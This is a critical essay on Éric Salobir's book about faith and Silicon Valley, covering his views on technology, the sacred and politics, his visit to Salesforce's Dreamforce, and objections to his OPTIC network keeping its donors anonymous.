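Salobir starts with the speed of change, which he argues leaves people hardly any time to learn to use one invention well before the next one comes. He compares the digital revolution with the invention of writing in Uruk, in Mesopotamia, some 5,200 years ago. About ten centuries passed before scribes were writing down the old oral stories, whereas personal computers, the web and smartphones all arrived within fifty years. After Bell's patent of 1876, the telephone took almost a century to reach 160 million subscribers. Mobile phones found as many buyers in fourteen years, and Apple sold its 160 millionth iPhone in under five.

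Salobir thinks progress can be regulated, though many conclude that it can't. He writes that no invisible hand guides technology. New technologies are, in his view, tools that are neither benevolent nor malevolent, and people become their slaves only by choosing to. He fears that many make this choice when they give up data about their habits in return for easier shopping and chatting.

Salobir cites Augustine to show that people are free. At sixteen, Augustine stole a load of pears and threw them to the pigs, and he later saw this pointless theft as proof of free will. Salobir concludes that nothing about the future is settled. But the story is about one person's choice, which is not enough to support that conclusion, because nobody can decide alone whether the world will have smartphones.

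Salobir seems aware of the problem, because he also compares technology to a lift that humanity has been riding for two million years. The lift has only ever gone up, stops for less time at each floor, and has no emergency button. Even people who refuse to get in have to go along, and people can control it only from inside. His own decision to work among the people who build the technology fits that last point.

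When Salobir calls technologies "tools", he means that they have no intentions of their own, not that their effects are neutral. According to Gautier Bergeret's January 2022 study guide to the book, which appears on a website for lay Dominicans, Salobir argues in later chapters that inventions change what it is to be human and that AI systems reflect the moral values of the people who design them.

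### What has no price

Salobir thinks Silicon Valley lacks a sense of the sacred. He writes that a society holds sacred the things it believes it must preserve under all circumstances, and these need not be religious. His examples include freedom of thought, the equal rights of all human beings and respect for nature.

Salobir thinks people still encounter the sacred alone, when they look at the Milky Way or, in his case, watch Cristiano Ronaldo score with an overhead kick. But he thinks the shared experience of it has weakened, and he feels this most strongly in Silicon Valley. He likens the sacred to the nitrogen in air, which appears to do nothing yet keeps the oxygen from becoming dangerously concentrated. He thinks reason needs to be diluted in the same way.

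This definition lets Salobir talk to atheists, since it concerns life on Earth and not the afterlife. He suggests that the climate crisis has given believers and unbelievers something they can both hold sacred, because for the first time all humans can say "we". But the definition doesn't settle what counts as sacred, and a founder who spends a fortune trying to defeat death may well consider that goal beyond price too.

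Salobir ends the book with his own answer, which is openly Christian. Bergeret reports that he argues for an ethics of virtue that puts faith, hope and charity first, and for taking Christ as the model instead of any general idea of human nature. A nonbeliever could easily accept his diagnosis and still reject this answer.

### Politics and the lookout

Salobir then argues for bringing technology back under political control. He blames the loss of that control on a libertarian streak in Silicon Valley that goes back to the communes of the 1960s, and quotes Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who in 2010 called technology an alternative to politics. Salobir responds with figures for Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, from a 2018 report by the Insight Center for Community Economic Development, an American non-profit. In the county, 28% of households had less than they needed to get by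 without help. A household of two adults and two children needed $107,000 a year.

He also worries about who decides what to invent. A company such as Apple or Amazon can put billions into balloons that bring the internet to remote places, or into glasses that let customers see a car in different colours. Executives base these decisions on the market, their customers' wishes and their own intuition, and their choices affect everyone. Salobir sees politics as how citizens can avoid having to accept the power of machines, or of other people, as fate. He wants neither a Californian utopia without government nor what he calls a Chinese dystopia.

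In the later chapters, Salobir calls AI a "factory of irresponsibility" when officials treat its results as the final word and not as an aid to judgement. Many experts, rapporteurs and politicians already stand between a local problem and the office in Paris or Brussels that decides on it. If each of them relies on a computed indicator, it becomes hard to say who made the decision. He also wants machines to assist workers, not replace them. Otherwise, he fears, designers and artists will keep their jobs and keep their children away from screens, while the poor will have plenty of digital entertainment but no work.

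His remedies are less developed than his warnings. He recommends "ethics by design", which means dealing with moral problems while engineers are still designing a system. Bergeret, who admires the book, had never heard of the idea and wonders whether it exists. He also points out that Salobir praises Europe's leadership on ethical questions without giving an example.

Salobir sees the Church as a lookout. A sentry in a watchtower once needed sharp eyes and some courage, he writes, but few people today can tell how big data or cheap genome tests will affect their lives, so they have to rely on watchers with the right moral and professional qualifications. Ethics committees and whistleblowers do some of this work, but he thinks there are too few of them and that they are seldom present where reason meets faith. He argues that the Church has a stake in the matter because it is the world's largest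 provider of education, health care and help for the poorest.

The Church's experience of running schools and hospitals doesn't make it an expert on algorithms, and Salobir doesn't claim it does. He describes OPTIC as a way to learn from specialists such as Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

### A priest at Dreamforce

The liveliest chapter in the publisher's excerpt is about Dreamforce, Salesforce's yearly gathering in San Francisco. Salobir went in late September, almost certainly in 2018, since he names that year's winner of the start-up contest. About 170,000 guests walked on artificial grass laid over the streets, among fake trees and a volcano that erupted every hour. His Roman collar hardly stood out among the people he met, who included Buddhist monks from the Périgord and employees dressed as giant soft toys. He also took selfies with the band Metallica.

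Marc Benioff, the founder of Salesforce, had invited Salobir because he wanted to know what someone close to the Vatican thought of the future he was building. Benioff said on stage that capitalism must become inclusive, meaning that it should reduce inequality. Salobir found the speech simple, inspired and "almost prophetic". Tony Prophet, the Salesforce executive responsible for equality, spoke next.

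The name leads Salobir to point out that the biblical prophets denounced the present rather than predicting the future. He can't imagine a chief executive telling an audience that the company's products improve its share price rather than humanity. He adds that the former Facebook executives who now condemn social media began doing so only after they had made their fortunes.

He is gentler with his host. He mentions that homelessness in San Francisco keeps growing as rents rise, but praises Benioff for backing a tax on large companies, including Salesforce, to house homeless people. He also liked a game in which Salesforce gave $50 to charity for each guest who completed a round of talks, product demonstrations and sponsors' stands. More than 20,000 took part, enough to reach the target of $1 million. Salobir calls the game clever and effective but doesn't mention that it was also good marketing.

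Bergeret calls Salobir an adviser to Benioff. The Dreamforce chapter describes only an invitation and a request for his opinion, not a formal role. But the two men stayed in contact, or at least in the same circles, since Benioff now co-chairs the AI for Good commission that Salobir joined in 2026.

### What he argues in public

In public Salobir makes much the same case as in the book, but emphasizes questions more than answers. In his March 2018 interview with Crux, during the Vatican hackathon, he said he wanted to ask people in Silicon Valley the "questions nobody asks them". His examples were self-driving cars and the prospect of AI judges deciding on probation. He said each new technology should leave people no less human than before. He was planning a boot camp where experienced theologians would talk with technologists in quick exchanges instead of the long speeches usual at theology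 meetings.

He also told Crux that companies need not choose between ethics and profit, because ethical firms earn more in the long run. His argument depends on this claim, because if it is true, an executive who understands all the consequences will do the right thing out of self-interest. But if ethical firms earn more only in some cases, some executives will fully understand the harm and still have a reason to continue.

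Two months earlier Salobir had spoken to several hundred guests at the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic cultural centre in Paris, alongside Hoffman, Google's finance chief Ruth Porat and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. Cassini describes him as an outstanding speaker who lectures on the place of humans in technology. She also quotes André Loesekrug-Pietri, a campaigner for a European innovation agency, who had met Salobir that March at a Berlin conference called "Daedalus or Icarus". Loesekrug-Pietri thought Salobir had come along just when many people were looking for meaning in the digital revolution.

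The myth fits one of Salobir's regular themes. He told Cassini that technology can lead people into hubris by making them believe it will save them, and called it the new golden calf, after the idol the Israelites worship in the Bible. He was talking about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. Laurence Devillers, a researcher at the CNRS who knows him from conferences, told Cassini that transhumanism is itself a religion, which is why believers take an interest in it.

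AgoraVox's *FOI, IA* (2026) presented his most recent interview on the subject, a video, on 11 June 2026. The announced topics were whether AI is compatible with Christian faith, what the Bible says about the place of humans, and the Pope's teaching on AI, with live questions from viewers. Pope Leo XIV had launched his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, at the Vatican on 25 May, so Salobir very probably discussed it. But the announcement doesn't mention the encyclical by name or give any of his views, and he doesn't appear to have published a written comment on it.

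The encyclical and Salobir's book disagree less than they first appear to. Leo writes that "we cannot consider AI to be morally neutral", in a passage that the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Stop AI* quotes, whereas Salobir called technologies mere tools in 2020. But Salobir also thought that AI carries its designers' values. They are even closer on responsibility. Leo warns against letting an algorithm select who is worthy when nobody answers for the judgement, which is very close to Salobir's idea of a factory of irresponsibility.

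### OPTIC's donors

The most concrete objection to Salobir's way of working is about money. In 2018 OPTIC kept the names of its donors private. Cassini could report only the names of its president, Prince Nikolaus of Liechtenstein, and of two board members who agreed to be identified, Hoffman and Carlo d'Asaro Biondo. D'Asaro Biondo, a Catholic, was Google's president of partnerships in Europe and also handled contacts between Google and the Vatican. He told Cassini that he wanted to get people who never think about technology to do so, and to keep human beings at the centre.

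In the dedication of *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, Salobir thanks all three men, along with James Manyika, as "mentors and accomplices". He was evidently fond of the people who oversaw his network.

Salobir defended keeping donors' names secret by saying that OPTIC didn't want anyone to think its research depended on private interests, and that people were helping in a personal capacity. This is a weak reply, because readers can't check whether the research is independent without the names. A personal gift from an executive also raises much the same question as a gift from the company if the executive's wealth is in its shares.

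The donors still appear to be unnamed, and later profiles of the Human Technology Foundation list no funders. Bergeret wrote in 2022 that Hoffman sat on the foundation's board, but that doesn't make him a donor. None of this shows that money influenced OPTIC's conclusions. Salobir could answer the suspicion most simply by publishing a list of donors and the amounts they gave.

Companies took part in some of the research. Salobir writes that the insurers in OPTIC's insurance project were aware of their responsibilities and wanted to help define rules that respect individuals. The researchers needed to know how insurers use data, and insurers were an obvious source. But these companies were also helping to shape the standards for their own business, and they had less reason to want strict standards than their customers, whom weak ones would harm.

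### Does private persuasion work?

Salobir defends his method by saying, "I refuse to demonise anyone," as he told Cassini. He believes that people do harm unintentionally, because their view of technology is incomplete. In the book he objects to "GAFAM", the French shorthand for Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, because it lumps together companies that earn their money in different ways, some depending far more than others on their users' attention or data. He writes that Silicon Valley's billionaires are neither vampires nor choirboys, and that they give away large sums.

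If executives do harm because they are missing something, it makes sense to talk to them. Salobir thinks such talks work only in private, where an executive can voice doubts that might upset investors, employees and customers.

Salobir's own book contains the best evidence against his view of executives. In it, he quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, on the addictive effects of social media. Parker said that its creators, including himself and Mark Zuckerberg, had understood the effects very well and "did it anyway". Good questions may help an executive who hasn't thought about a harm, but one who knows about it and profits from it needs a different incentive, such as a law.

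Salobir's own call for more politics supports this objection, because the citizens he wants to protect from other people's power are absent when a few executives and churchmen meet privately. He could answer that he has also worked in public, for instance on France's National Digital Council, and that lawmakers also need someone who knows what is coming. That answer is reasonable as long as the private talks inform public debate.

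Frédéric Louzeau, a priest and research director at the Collège des Bernardins, told Cassini that Salobir's optimism was interesting but deserved questioning. She had just asked whether Salobir had become too close to his billionaire friends. Louzeau was hardly accusing him of anything, but his doubt counts for more because he had worked with OPTIC and knew the network from inside.

Others worry that the Church makes companies look respectable by meeting them. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the Durango Herald reports that some critics saw his invitation as a papal stamp of approval. Salobir had no known part in it, although USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased* (2026) traces the Vatican's contacts with technology companies back to the Minerva Dialogues, which he helped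 to found.

The objection applies better to his public events than to his private ones. A company can't easily advertise a meeting it has agreed to keep confidential, but Porat's appearance beside a popular priest at the Bernardins was public. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from holding an executive to a promise made in a private meeting.

Olah's speech partly supports Salobir. According to Africanews' *'Disarm' AI to protect against new forms of slavery, Pope Leo warns* (2026), Olah asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Salobir has spent years informing himself at Dreamforce and in research laboratories. But Olah also wanted moral voices that the industry's incentives can't bend, and Salobir can't easily show that he is one while his network's donors remain anonymous.

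No company is known to have changed a decision because of Salobir or OPTIC. Benioff supported the homelessness tax, but Salobir describes that as Benioff's own campaign and takes no credit for it. The clearest change of mind on record is Salobir's own, after his breakfast with Hoffman. Other changes may have stayed confidential, but the rule at OPTIC's meetings doesn't stop executives from talking about their own decisions, and Hoffman has spoken openly about the discussions in Rome. Salobir told Crux in 2018 that he wanted to change Silicon Valley's mindset, but he was modest about OPTIC's power to do it, saying, "We are not the decision-makers."
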